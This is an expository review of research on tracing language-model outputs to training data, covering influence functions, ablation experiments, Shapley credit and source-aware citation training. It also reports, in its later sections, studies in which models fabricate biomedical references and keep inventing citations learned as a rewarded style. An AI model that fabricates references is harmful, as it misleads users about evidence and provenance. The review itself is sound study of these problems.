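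The tail-patch also seems to favour TrackStar, because both use gradients from the finished model. But plain gradient products, which in theory predict the effect of a single training step, raised the probability by only 0.04 points on the training data. Chang and colleagues conclude that TrackStar's corrections, such as scaling gradients to equal length, remove noise. They also found that TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often when the model was larger or had trained for longer, so the gap between support and influence may be smaller in today's much larger models.

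### Removing ten documents for each entity

Jiao and colleagues also used their documents with swapped names, which covered 20 entities, to test whether attribution methods had found the causes of false answers. They selected questions that the trained model answered with the planted falsehood in all five attempts. They then removed each method's top ten documents for each entity and retrained. The table shows how often the new models still gave the false answer.

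| Documents chosen by | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Hidden-state similarity | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Plain gradient products | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient similarity | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS, another method that compares gradients | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| EK-FAC | 15.5% | 14.8% | not run |

Jiao and colleagues chose questions to which the original models always gave the false answer. Pythia-1B gave the planted answer to only 9% of all the held-out questions, so its false answers to the chosen ones may have depended partly on the luck of that training run. Retraining could have produced fewer of them even if the ten documents removed had been irrelevant. The results include no comparison with removing random documents, so there is no way to tell how much of the fall under any method came from removing the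 documents it selected.

The differences between methods are more informative, since all the methods were tested on the same questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, gradient similarity and hidden-state similarity ranked almost the same share of the labelled sources in the top 50 (62.6% and 62.5%). Yet after retraining, the model still gave the false answer 1.0% of the time with one method and 20.2% with the other. The two methods may have chosen documents with very different effects, or one of the retrained models may have been unusual. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five rounds of questions but don't report repeating the training with different seeds.

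They found a sharper split on a set of true facts adapted from FTRACE. In Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 placed 87% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 4% for LESS. But the retrained model still answered correctly 39% of the time after they removed BM25's top ten documents, and only 29% of the time after they removed LESS's. This agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding that the documents with the most effect often don't state the fact. Again, they didn't remove random documents for comparison, so retraining alone may have caused some of the fall in both cases.

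### Deleting, repeating and rewriting the same examples

A document's measured effect also depends on what the experimenter does to it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 instruction-response pairs. They used EK-FAC to predict which 1,600 examples would most strengthen a behaviour and which 1,600 would most weaken it. The main behaviour was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They then retrained the models after deleting these examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their responses. They kept the order of the data fixed and made the same changes to random examples for comparison.

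Deleting examples or doubling their weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the number of examples to 800 or 3,200 didn't produce a steady pattern. Rewriting responses so that they declined to answer worked much better. It raised the share of unanswerable questions that OLMo2-7B declined from 47% to 60% when the rewritten examples were those predicted to strengthen the behaviour, to 63% when they were those predicted to weaken it, and to only 50% when they were chosen at random.

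They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives OLMo2-7B's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score is safer. The score was 0.841 with the original data.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
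| Response replaced with a refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Response replaced with compliance | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the first group lowered the score and doubling the weight of the second raised it, the opposite of what the influence scores predicted. Deleting either group gave the same result, and deleting random examples lowered the score further. But when Luo and colleagues replaced the responses with compliant ones, the first group's examples lowered the score far more than random examples did. The difference was much smaller on WildJailbreak, another set of harmful requests, where the score fell from 0.792 to 0.334 with the first group and to 0.346 with random examples.

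Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can identify good places to intervene even when deletion has little effect. This is useful to a developer who wants to change a model, but it isn't evidence of provenance. Rewriting a response tests the effect of the new response. Many of the selected examples in the main experiment involved unanswerable questions, so replacing their responses with refusals trained the model directly on the behaviour being measured. The deletion test examines whether the original responses had shaped the model, and deleting the selected examples did not reliably have more effect than deleting random ones. Luo and colleagues don't give a detection limit for those deletions, so the original responses may still have had an effect too small to detect.

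## Removing every document that carries a fact, a construction or a style

Suppose ten training documents each state the same fact, and any one of them is enough for a model to learn it. Removing one document has no effect, because the model can still learn the fact from the other nine. A test that removes documents one at a time would therefore give each a score of zero, even though removing all ten would prevent the model from learning the fact.

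Training on random subsets doesn't solve this. A random half of the corpus lacks all ten documents only about once in 1,024 draws, so the linear datamodeling score would rarely reflect the effect of removing them all. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid this score for a similar reason in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, which studies image generators. A reduced training set may still contain enough examples of a common feature, and the model changes little until their number falls below some threshold.

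One way to share the credit is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Imagine adding the documents to the training data one at a time and crediting each with the change it makes on arrival. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. Let v(S) be 1 if a model trained with the set S of these documents knows the fact, and 0 if it doesn't. For n documents, which together form the set D, the value of document i is

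$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

In the example, the bracket equals 1 only when S is empty, because only the first document added has any effect. Each document comes first in a tenth of the orders, so its share is 0! × 9!/10! = 0.1. The ten shares add up to 1, which is the effect of removing all ten documents.

Removing documents one at a time can also give too much credit. If a model needs two documents to work out an answer, such as one with a musician's birth date and one with an album's release date, removing either loses the answer. Each document scores 1, although the effect of removing both is also 1. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each.

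The shares depend on what counts as one contributor. Suppose ten publishers own one document each, and one of them posts nine more copies of its document. It now receives 53% of the credit if each document counts as a contributor, because it owns 10 of the 19, but still 10% if each publisher does. The exact calculation also needs a trained model for each of the 1,024 subsets of ten documents, and every further document doubles that number. A positive share doesn't mean that removing the document would have changed anything.

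Data ablation removes the whole class of documents at once, which avoids the problem of redundancy within the class. It tests whether the model learned something from the class, but not which documents it learned from.

### Four grammatical constructions

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used data ablation to check influence functions. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained two models from the same random weights, one on the whole corpus and the other only on the sentences without that property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. Success on these items seems to depend on the removed sentences, so influence functions should rank those sentences highly for the model that trained on them.

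Each grammatical test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one. A model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the results for the largest model, which was trained on 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. Precision at ten is the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that came from the removed set. The table gives it for K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC.

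| Construction | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, construction removed | Items that depended on it | Precision at ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Negative polarity items (words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation) | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 | 51% |
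| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 | 86% |
| Word order in questions ("wh-islands") | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 | 50% |

The models trained on less text had often not learned the construction even from the unfiltered corpus. Removing the reflexives raised accuracy on them from 58.1% to 61.7% with 68 million tokens, but lowered it from 74.7% to 30.5% with 1.3 billion. For quantifiers after "there", removal had a larger effect in the smallest corpus, where accuracy fell 23 points, than in the largest, where it fell 7. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples of this construction, which is also easy to learn. If so, redundancy would again explain the result, because a larger corpus would contain more of the missed examples and a few may be enough.

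K-FAC did better than TrackStar and plain gradient similarity on all four constructions, but its precision depends partly on how the experiment scores the pairs. The tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens and keeps the other reflexives whole, which lowers the total probability of sentences with "himself". When Sindlinger and colleagues corrected for length, the number of reflexive items that depended on the removed sentences fell from 354 to 222, and K-FAC's precision on them rose from 30% to 46%. For negative polarity, the same correction left only eight items and lowered precision to 28%.

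BM25 scored 100% on reflexives. The experiment ranked each training sentence by its score for the correct sentence minus its score for the incorrect one. The two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in the pronoun, so BM25 ranks sentences with "himself" and without "herself" highest, and nearly all of these belong to the removed set. The perfect score shows only that one word is enough to identify the construction. BM25 also matched the best influence method on word order in questions, but it did worse on the other two constructions and on facts.

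Someone tracing a real output has no incorrect alternative to compare it with, so Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone, without subtracting their influence on an incorrect one. The results were similar for quantifiers, question word order and facts, but not for reflexives and negative polarity items, where the subtraction was essential.

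Many of the top-ranked sentences from outside the removed set shared some features with the removed sentences. For "the boy hurt himself", such a sentence might be "the boy hurt his knee". For negative polarity items, some had only a negation and others only a polarity item. Sindlinger and colleagues count such sentences as indirectly relevant, but this is a linguistic judgement because they didn't retrain a model without those sentences.

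### Facts that survive without the sentences that state them

Sindlinger and colleagues tested factual knowledge with BEAR, a set of 7,731 facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each fact, the model chooses among an average of 32 possible answers, and the fact counts as known only if the model ranks the right answer first under three different phrasings. They tested the model described above and another trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. To give the models a fair chance to learn each fact, they kept only those whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, occurred together at least ten times in the corpus. This left 601 facts for the first model and 3,221 for the Wikipedia model.

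Researchers removed every sentence that named both entities in a fact the model had learned. They also removed sentences that named only one of the two, unless that entity had at least 30,000 mentions, because removing every mention of an entity as common as France would change the whole corpus. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points in the first model, from 18.8% to 15.1%, and by 3.2 points in the Wikipedia model, from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filtered versions of the two models missed 52 and 261 facts, respectively, that the full versions got right.

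Filtering led to gains as well as losses. The full Wikipedia model got about 660 facts right and the filtered one about 557, a net loss of about 103. Since the filtered model lost 261 facts, it must also have gained about 158 that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering removed competing answers. With fewer sentences about Warsaw, for instance, a model may more easily choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

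Chance may explain some of the gains too, because each condition had only one training run and the two runs used their data in different orders. If chance produced all the gains and an equal number of losses, more than half of the 261 facts would have been lost even without the removal. Retraining after removing random sentences would have shown how many facts are lost by chance, but Sindlinger and colleagues don't report such a run. Chance is a less likely explanation for some of the grammar results, such as those for quantifiers after "there", where the filtered model lost 69 items and gained only about one.

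The model still got about 400 of the 660 known facts right when trained without the sentences that stated them, though the filter may have missed some. Some of these facts, like the native language of the man from Amsterdam, can probably be guessed from other things the model has learned.

Influence functions recovered the removed sentences less well for facts than for most of the constructions. Precision at ten was at most 35% for the first model and 26% for the Wikipedia model. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Some others contained only the relation, such as "capital of", with a different answer or none.

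These sentences may be surface matches. About 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," which names the city but states no fact about it. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention in a very short text a lot of weight.

But they may also be real indirect evidence. Repeated mentions of Buenos Aires can make it a more likely answer to any question about a city. For the less common entities, the experiment also removed sentences that named only one of the two, but the precision figure counts those sentences as misses. Removing some of these "misses" may therefore have made the model stop answering correctly.

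One could decide this by removing the top-ranked sentences that name only one entity, retraining the model, and comparing the result with that of removing other sentences that name the same entity. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't run this test for facts, but another group has run a similar one for grammar.

### Sentences that teach a construction without containing it

Earlier studies showed that models can learn a construction from text that lacks it. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training data, and models still learned to accept them because of related constructions. Patil and colleagues (2024) removed a range of constructions from Wikipedia text, and the effects on accuracy were mostly modest. In Oba and colleagues (2024), by contrast, models learned how to use an invented word from sentences that contained the tested pattern, but not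 from related sentences.

Studies that filter the corpus show that indirect evidence exists, but not which sentences provide it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to look for those sentences. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 constructions, they ranked the sentences by influence, set aside those that contained the construction, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained from the same starting weights with the data in the same order.

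Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop appeared for all 15 constructions in all five models and ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 had less effect. The effect was specific to particular constructions, since removing the sentences selected for one construction lowered accuracy on that construction by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3.

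The selected sentences shared more structure than vocabulary with the test sentences. Their vocabulary, measured by BM25, was only 15% to 33% closer to the test sentences than the random group's was. But for the 11 constructions that could be compared, they met the construction's structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as the random group did. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped with pairs in which a reflexive must agree with a distant subject. It has the reflexive and the subject, but not the clause that separates them in the test.

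For the five constructions with enough examples, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences that contained the construction. This had less effect than removing the indirect evidence, but the comparison was uneven because they chose the direct evidence at random and the indirect evidence for its high influence. They also removed only 13% to 87% of the direct evidence, so the model could still have learned the construction from the sentences that remained.

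Some of the evidence classed as indirect was actually direct. The filter for agreement between words like "those" and the following noun looked only for nouns on the test's own word list, so a sentence with "those products" counted as indirect. The largest drops also tended to involve constructions that the models had barely learned. The original models scored only 31% on one of these, well below chance. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the removal may only have shifted the models' preferences for the test's fixed sentence patterns.

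Still, these results are good evidence that a sentence can matter for learning a construction without containing it. In Sindlinger and colleagues' grammar experiment, it would be wrong to dismiss "the boy hurt his knee" as a surface match just because it lacks a reflexive. For facts, the closest evidence comes from experiments that removed names.

### Removing the names in a fact

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took a partly trained copy of OLMo 2, changed the documents it would see next, and resumed training. They could then compare the result with a model that had continued on the original documents. They did this with the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, early in training, when the models were learning most of the facts in the test.

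One experiment focused on facts that a model had first learned from a particular stretch of data. The first condition replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France. These made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always choosing the most common answer. The second condition replaced every document that mentioned either entity, or 17% to 44% of the documents, and the model didn't learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either condition.

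Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that models learn a fact from documents that mention its entities, and not only from those that mention both. This supports the idea that a sentence with only one of the names can help a model learn the fact. But the larger removal also took out the documents with both names, so it doesn't isolate the effect of documents with only one. It also meant that the model saw the names less often. A model that has rarely seen "Paris" may fail to choose it even if it has picked up some evidence about France's capital.

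The model had already trained on earlier data that Nadkarni and colleagues left unchanged. That data may have stated the same facts, which is another possible reason why the smaller removal only partly worked. They also ran the experiment in reverse by moving documents with both names to an earlier point in training. The model then learned more of the facts early, but still not all of them.

For exam-style questions, which often don't involve two named entities, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the 1,000 documents per question that a search method scored highest. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 90% to 48% when BM25 chose the documents and to 59% when a method based on text embeddings did. On MMLU, a broader test, it fell from 90% to 76% with BM25 and to 86% with embeddings. BM25 therefore found documents that affected the model's accuracy, not just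 ones that resembled the questions. Nadkarni and colleagues didn't test influence functions, which might have found more of these documents.

They used the same approach to study gender bias, which a model can learn even if no single document states it. They swapped the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned a stereotyped profession. The model's advantage on sentences that fit the stereotype then shrank. The bias came from a pattern across many documents, so a search for a single source would have missed the cause.

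*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Carré and colleagues, 2026) suppressed the part of the training signal linked to named entities during pretraining. The resulting models lost almost all ability to recall facts without a source. They answered questions from a supplied passage as well as ordinary models did, and often better, so the loss was specific to remembered facts. Like the larger removal in *Rewriting History*, this connects factual recall to training on names, but it can't trace a fact to particular documents.

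### When the question is where a style came from

A shared style is a distraction when tracing a fact, but the documents written in a style are the obvious candidates for its source, and the ones that resemble a model's output may also be the ones that caused it. Mansour and Heckel's models, which differed only in their training corpus, predicted text best when it was in the style they had trained on. It is much harder to show that one author or artist among those documents affected the output.

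Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, tried to trace both content and style. Their method, DABGO, makes two altered copies of a model, one trained slightly towards a text the model has generated and the other slightly away from it. It then ranks the training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies. The idea is that influence is symmetric, since the product of two texts' gradients is the same whichever one the model trains on.

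They trained small GPT-2-style models on two collections. The first was 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts, whose style is mostly uniform, so a method has to rely on content. The second was 2 million tokens of literary text from Project Gutenberg, where style varies by author and period. They tested each method with a version of the tail-patch that trains on all the top-ranked passages together in one step. The table gives the average change in the generated text's probability, in percent, whether up or down.

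| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

On Wikipedia, the single passage chosen by BM25 had more effect than DABGO's top twenty passages combined. On Gutenberg, DABGO's top twenty had nearly five times the effect of its top one. Berdoz and colleagues infer that stylistic influence usually comes from many passages rather than one. The result fits this explanation, but the measure also favours DABGO, because both rely on how small training steps connect two texts. The measure counts a passage that makes the text less likely as much as one that makes it more likely.

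Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the Gutenberg model after removing the 20, 50 or 100 passages ranked highest by each method for four generated texts, at most 0.6% of the training set. Removing DABGO's top passages raised the loss on those texts more than removing those from BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. This is better evidence of causation than the tail-patch, though four texts is a small sample. The removals were also incomplete. The books had been cut into overlapping passages, so most of the words in a removed passage also appeared in its neighbours, which could stay in the training data.

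The experiment doesn't separate style from subject either. In the main example, the prompt was a sentence from Edward P. Roe's *His Sombre Rivals*, and the model continued it with a confused battle scene told in the first person. The passage DABGO ranked highest was from the same novel. It had the same author as the prompt, and like the continuation it was a battle scene told in the first person. Any of these similarities could explain its rank. Some of the continuation's style may also have come from the prompt, since a model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given.

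Zhang and colleagues trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, on equal numbers of ukiyo-e prints and post-impressionist paintings. They then deleted all the images in one style and retrained. For comparison, they also retrained after deleting the same number of images at random, half from each style. They measured the models' error in removing noise from new images in both styles.

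Let c be the deleted style, and let E be the average error on images in a given style. Their measure of the effect is

$$\Delta_c=\left[E_{\text{style deleted}}(c)-E_{\text{random deleted}}(c)\right]-\left[E_{\text{style deleted}}(\text{other})-E_{\text{random deleted}}(\text{other})\right].$$

A positive value means that deleting a style hurt the model more on that style than on the other, after allowing for random deletion. The values were 0.00127 for ukiyo-e and 0.00146 for post-impressionism.

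The formula doesn't show how much of this came from losing the deleted style. Deleting every ukiyo-e print leaves all the post-impressionist paintings, while random deletion leaves only half of them. The model trained without the prints may therefore have become better at post-impressionism, which would also make the result positive. The work on these images started from Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a large collection of images. If the deletion test also used it, the model had probably learned something about both styles before the experiment began.

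Removing a whole style also can't show that an output's style came from a particular person's work. Zhang and colleagues didn't delete one artist's work and retrain, and Berdoz and colleagues didn't do this for one author.

### Why one writer can stand in for another

Writers in the same genre share much of what a model needs to imitate any of them. Five war novelists may all use a first-person narrator, short reports of movement and the same military vocabulary. As an invented example, suppose that the loss on a new battle scene depends only on how many of the five are in the training data.

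| War novelists in the training data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the scene | 4.00 | 3.40 | 3.25 | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.10 |

Removing any one author from the full set raises the loss by 0.02, which could easily be indistinguishable from the variation between seeds. Removing all five raises it by 0.90. Because the authors are interchangeable here, each has a Shapley value of 0.18, nine times the effect of removing that author alone. Each author could fairly claim a share of the credit for the genre, but not that the model would have written differently without that author's books.

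Real authors are only partly interchangeable. One of the five might use an unusual rhythm or invented military terms that a model could learn only from that author or from people who quote or imitate them. A test for that author should therefore measure these distinctive features, not just whether the output sounds like a war novel. It should remove the author's books along with copies and long quotations, and the control should remove the same amount of text by another war novelist. If both removals have the same effect, the model has learned the genre, and the output's resemblance to one author is no reason to credit that author above the others.

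## When a model names its training sources from memory

A chatbot without web access will often name a book or a website when a user asks where it learned something. Ordinary training gives it little basis for the answer. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) point out in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* that developers usually train models on text "disjoint from its origin". Citations inside the training text don't help much, because they name the works the writer relied on. Suppose a model is trained on a review article by Jones that says emperor penguins can dive below 500 metres and cites Smith. The model may learn to write "Smith" after this claim, although it learned the claim from Jones and may never have been trained on Smith's paper.

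A model can still guess a source from the topic and register of its answer. A drug dose probably came from a medical reference work, and a complaint about a phone from a forum. Such guesses could often be right even if the model retained nothing about where the fact appeared in its training data.

Models retain some trace of when they learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six successive batches of facts about people, giving each person a made-up name. A simple classifier that read the model's hidden states distinguished names in the first batch from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. In a version with two batches, the model learned to report which batch a name came from with about 80% accuracy. The trace was much weaker for individual training examples. When both batches covered the same people and only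 the questions differed, the classifier matched a question to its batch with only about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Timing could hint at a source if a developer trained on one source after another, but it doesn't record which source was used.

### Invented references

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. In 55.4% of the responses, the title matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses.

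Many of the references to real papers also contained errors. Among those with a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. The models usually got the first author right and invented the others. This may be because other papers often shorten an author list to the first author and "et al.", so the first author's name appears far more often in training data.

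Even a reference with no errors is weak evidence of provenance. Topaz and colleagues checked whether each paper existed, but not whether it supported the passage or whether the model had learned anything from it. For 50 of the 69 passages, the reference they removed was a fabrication that had appeared in print, so there was no real paper to recover. The models rarely reproduced these fabrications and generally made up new ones. An invented reference is an extreme case of corpus style because it uses the names, journals and phrasing of a field but does not correspond to any real document.

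*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Newer models don't always invent fewer references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that, without internet access, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models released in 2026 cited sources far more often than their 2025 predecessors, so each response contained more fake references on average. The paper suggests that developers had rewarded the models for citing sources found with a search tool, and that the models kept citing when they didn't have the tool. If so, the models have learned to treat citations as part of the style of a good answer.

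### Asking for the source of a fact

The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counts 18 studies of whether a language model alone can correctly attribute text to a source of evidence. This question is mainly about whether the source supports the text, not whether it caused the model to produce the text.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CitePretrain*, asked GPT-4.1 to answer questions and give the titles of supporting documents. Its citations were correct 23% of the time for questions based on Wikipedia and 0% for those based on Common Crawl or arXiv papers. The zero for Common Crawl means little, because many web pages have no stable title and Huang and colleagues had another model write titles for them. But the arXiv papers have real titles, and GPT-4.1 failed to cite them correctly even though its answers about them scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy.

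Wikipedia is easier partly because an article's title is usually the name of its subject. Someone who asks when a band formed has already named the most likely article. Huang and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The model answered only 34.7% of them correctly, but 59.6% of its citations were right, so it could often guess the article without knowing the answer.

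### Attaching identifiers during training

Developers can add a label of origin if ordinary training provides none. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They generated 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four made-up people, such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams." Each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's identifier combined the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

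Khalifa and colleagues first trained the model on all the documents with their identifiers. In the next step, called instruction tuning, they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with answers that ended in an identifier. The main test used the other half, so the model had to cite documents it had never practised citing. It could output only existing identifiers.

The model cited the untaught documents poorly when the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of the document. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model associates an identifier at the end with the whole document, whereas a question concerns a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked, but it added about 80% to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Keeping the identifier at the end also worked when the model was taught to recite the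 rest of the document before citing it.

With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those answers. With random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, it answered 95.9% correctly, and its first choice was right for 39.8% of those. The model can't guess a random number from a document's topic or style, so it must have learned a link between the facts and their identifiers.

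This result depended on data augmentation, in this case training on several copies of each document, each with its sentences in a different order. A model that has seen a fact in only one position often can't recall it in answer to a new question. Shuffling also changes the text before each identifier, which probably helps the model connect the identifier to individual facts instead of a fixed sequence. Khalifa and colleagues also tried copying facts into other documents, which improved the answers but not the citations. The comparison may be unfair, since a copied fact appears in several documents and no longer has a single correct identifier.

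### From invented biographies to real documents

Huang and colleagues extended this work to Wikipedia, Common Crawl, arXiv and a set of newly invented documents, about 392 million tokens in all. They used document titles as identifiers and trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their baseline, Passive Indexing, adds the title to the end of each stretch of text.

Active Indexing adds two kinds of generated examples. The first teaches the model to go from source to fact, using questions that include a document's title and answers that contain facts from that document. The second teaches it to go from fact to source, using answers that combine passages from two to four documents, with a title after each claim. Together they added about seven times as much text as the original corpus contained.

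The table gives citation precision, the percentage of citations that were correct. For Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a citation counted as correct if the document supported the claim. For the other two collections, a citation had to name the document the question was based on.

| Model and training | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | arXiv | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, instruction tuning only | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
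| 7B, Passive Indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 7B, Active Indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| 3B, Passive Indexing | 17.1 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 3B, Active Indexing | 23.9 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 10.5 |

The largest gain over Passive Indexing was 30.2 points, for the 7B model on arXiv. Even so, about two-thirds of that model's citations to arXiv papers were wrong.

In a separate experiment on the invented documents, precision was still rising when the added text reached 16 times the size of the original. Simply repeating the documents and titles raised the share of full documents that the model could match to their titles from 27.0% to 74.6%, but lowered the share of its own answers that it could match from 7.8% to 6.0%. With Active Indexing, these shares were 95.2% and 54.2%. A model can therefore memorise which title belongs to a document without being able to cite that document for a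 fact.

### What a correct identifier proves

Huang and colleagues tested whether the model was guessing titles that sounded right. They compared each question and answer with all 6,822 titles in the set of invented documents. In over 90% of cases, at least one wrong title was closer in meaning to the question and answer than the right one was. Precision was 55.9% where the right title was easiest to guess and still 40.0% where it was hardest.

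Guessing from the title alone can't explain this. But the model had also trained on the documents, so it might have matched an answer to a document's topic without linking the specific fact to it. In one mistake, it answered a question about internet access in Boston and cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which fits the topic but doesn't support the answer. Asking about facts that fit a document's topic but don't appear in it would help to show whether the model links specific facts to documents or only matches topics.

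A model can learn the link between a fact and its label even if it learned the fact from a different document. On the arXiv questions, the 7B model scored 65.9 for accuracy with instruction tuning alone and 66.6 with Active Indexing, while its citation precision rose from 0.6% to 32.6%. This comparison is a rough form of counterfactual retraining. The model answered almost as well, on average, without the extra training on the labelled papers, so that training seems to have taught it many citations but few answers. It may have learned the answers from the same papers during its original pretraining, in which case a cited title could still be the true source, or it may have learned them from textbooks or other papers.

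In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the model correctly gave 19 May 2023 as the date of the last game of a basketball season in Copenhagen, but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen". The date came from an invented document about intramural sports, so the model almost certainly learned it from that document or from examples generated from it. In a sample of answers about the invented documents, 6.2% had the opposite problem, with the right citation but the wrong answer.

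Huang and colleagues argue that reproducing an identifier is evidence of both where the model learned a fact and what supports it, because training presented the fact and the identifier together. This is reasonable when only the labelled document contains the fact, as in Khalifa and colleagues' biographies. For facts that appear all over the web, the argument would need a removal test, which Huang and colleagues didn't run. The generated examples add another problem, because the model may have learned a fact from another model's summary of the document rather than the document itself.

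Labels for whole datasets are easier to guess. *DebugLM* gave each of five fine-tuning datasets its own tag, and the trained models named the right one about 96% of the time on new questions. A separate one-billion-parameter classifier, trained to recognise the datasets from text, was right about 98% of the time. The tags are therefore no evidence of more than recognition, by the standard of the style-only control. Because the questions were new, a correct tag identifies the dataset a question resembles, and the answer may have come from pretraining.

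*DebugLM* tried to rule out the possibility that the models were relying on style by turning two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. The models still named the right dataset in most cases, while the text-matching methods failed. But a single letter gives those methods almost nothing to match, and the models could still read the questions, where a medical topic, for example, is easy to recognise whatever the format of the answer.

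### A test with facts in unexpected places

A better test would put facts in sources that don't match their style. Researchers could train a model on labelled encyclopaedia articles and forum posts, adding invented encyclopaedic facts, such as the year a bridge opened, only to forum posts, and invented forum-style remarks, such as a complaint about a café's chips, only to encyclopaedia articles. These misplaced items would have to be rare, or the model would learn that style is a poor guide to the source. The researchers would then ask about each item in neutral wording and count the source the model named only if it had also answered the question about the item correctly.

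No published study seems to have run this test, so the table is an illustration. It shows which source the model would name under each explanation. In the last two rows, the training label is deliberately wrong.

| Item | Appears only in | Label in training | If the model learned a link from fact to label | If it infers the source from register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge date | Encyclopaedia | Encyclopaedia | Encyclopaedia | Encyclopaedia |
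| Café complaint | Forum | Forum | Forum | Forum |
| Bridge date | Forum | Forum | Forum | Encyclopaedia |
| Café complaint | Encyclopaedia | Encyclopaedia | Encyclopaedia | Forum |
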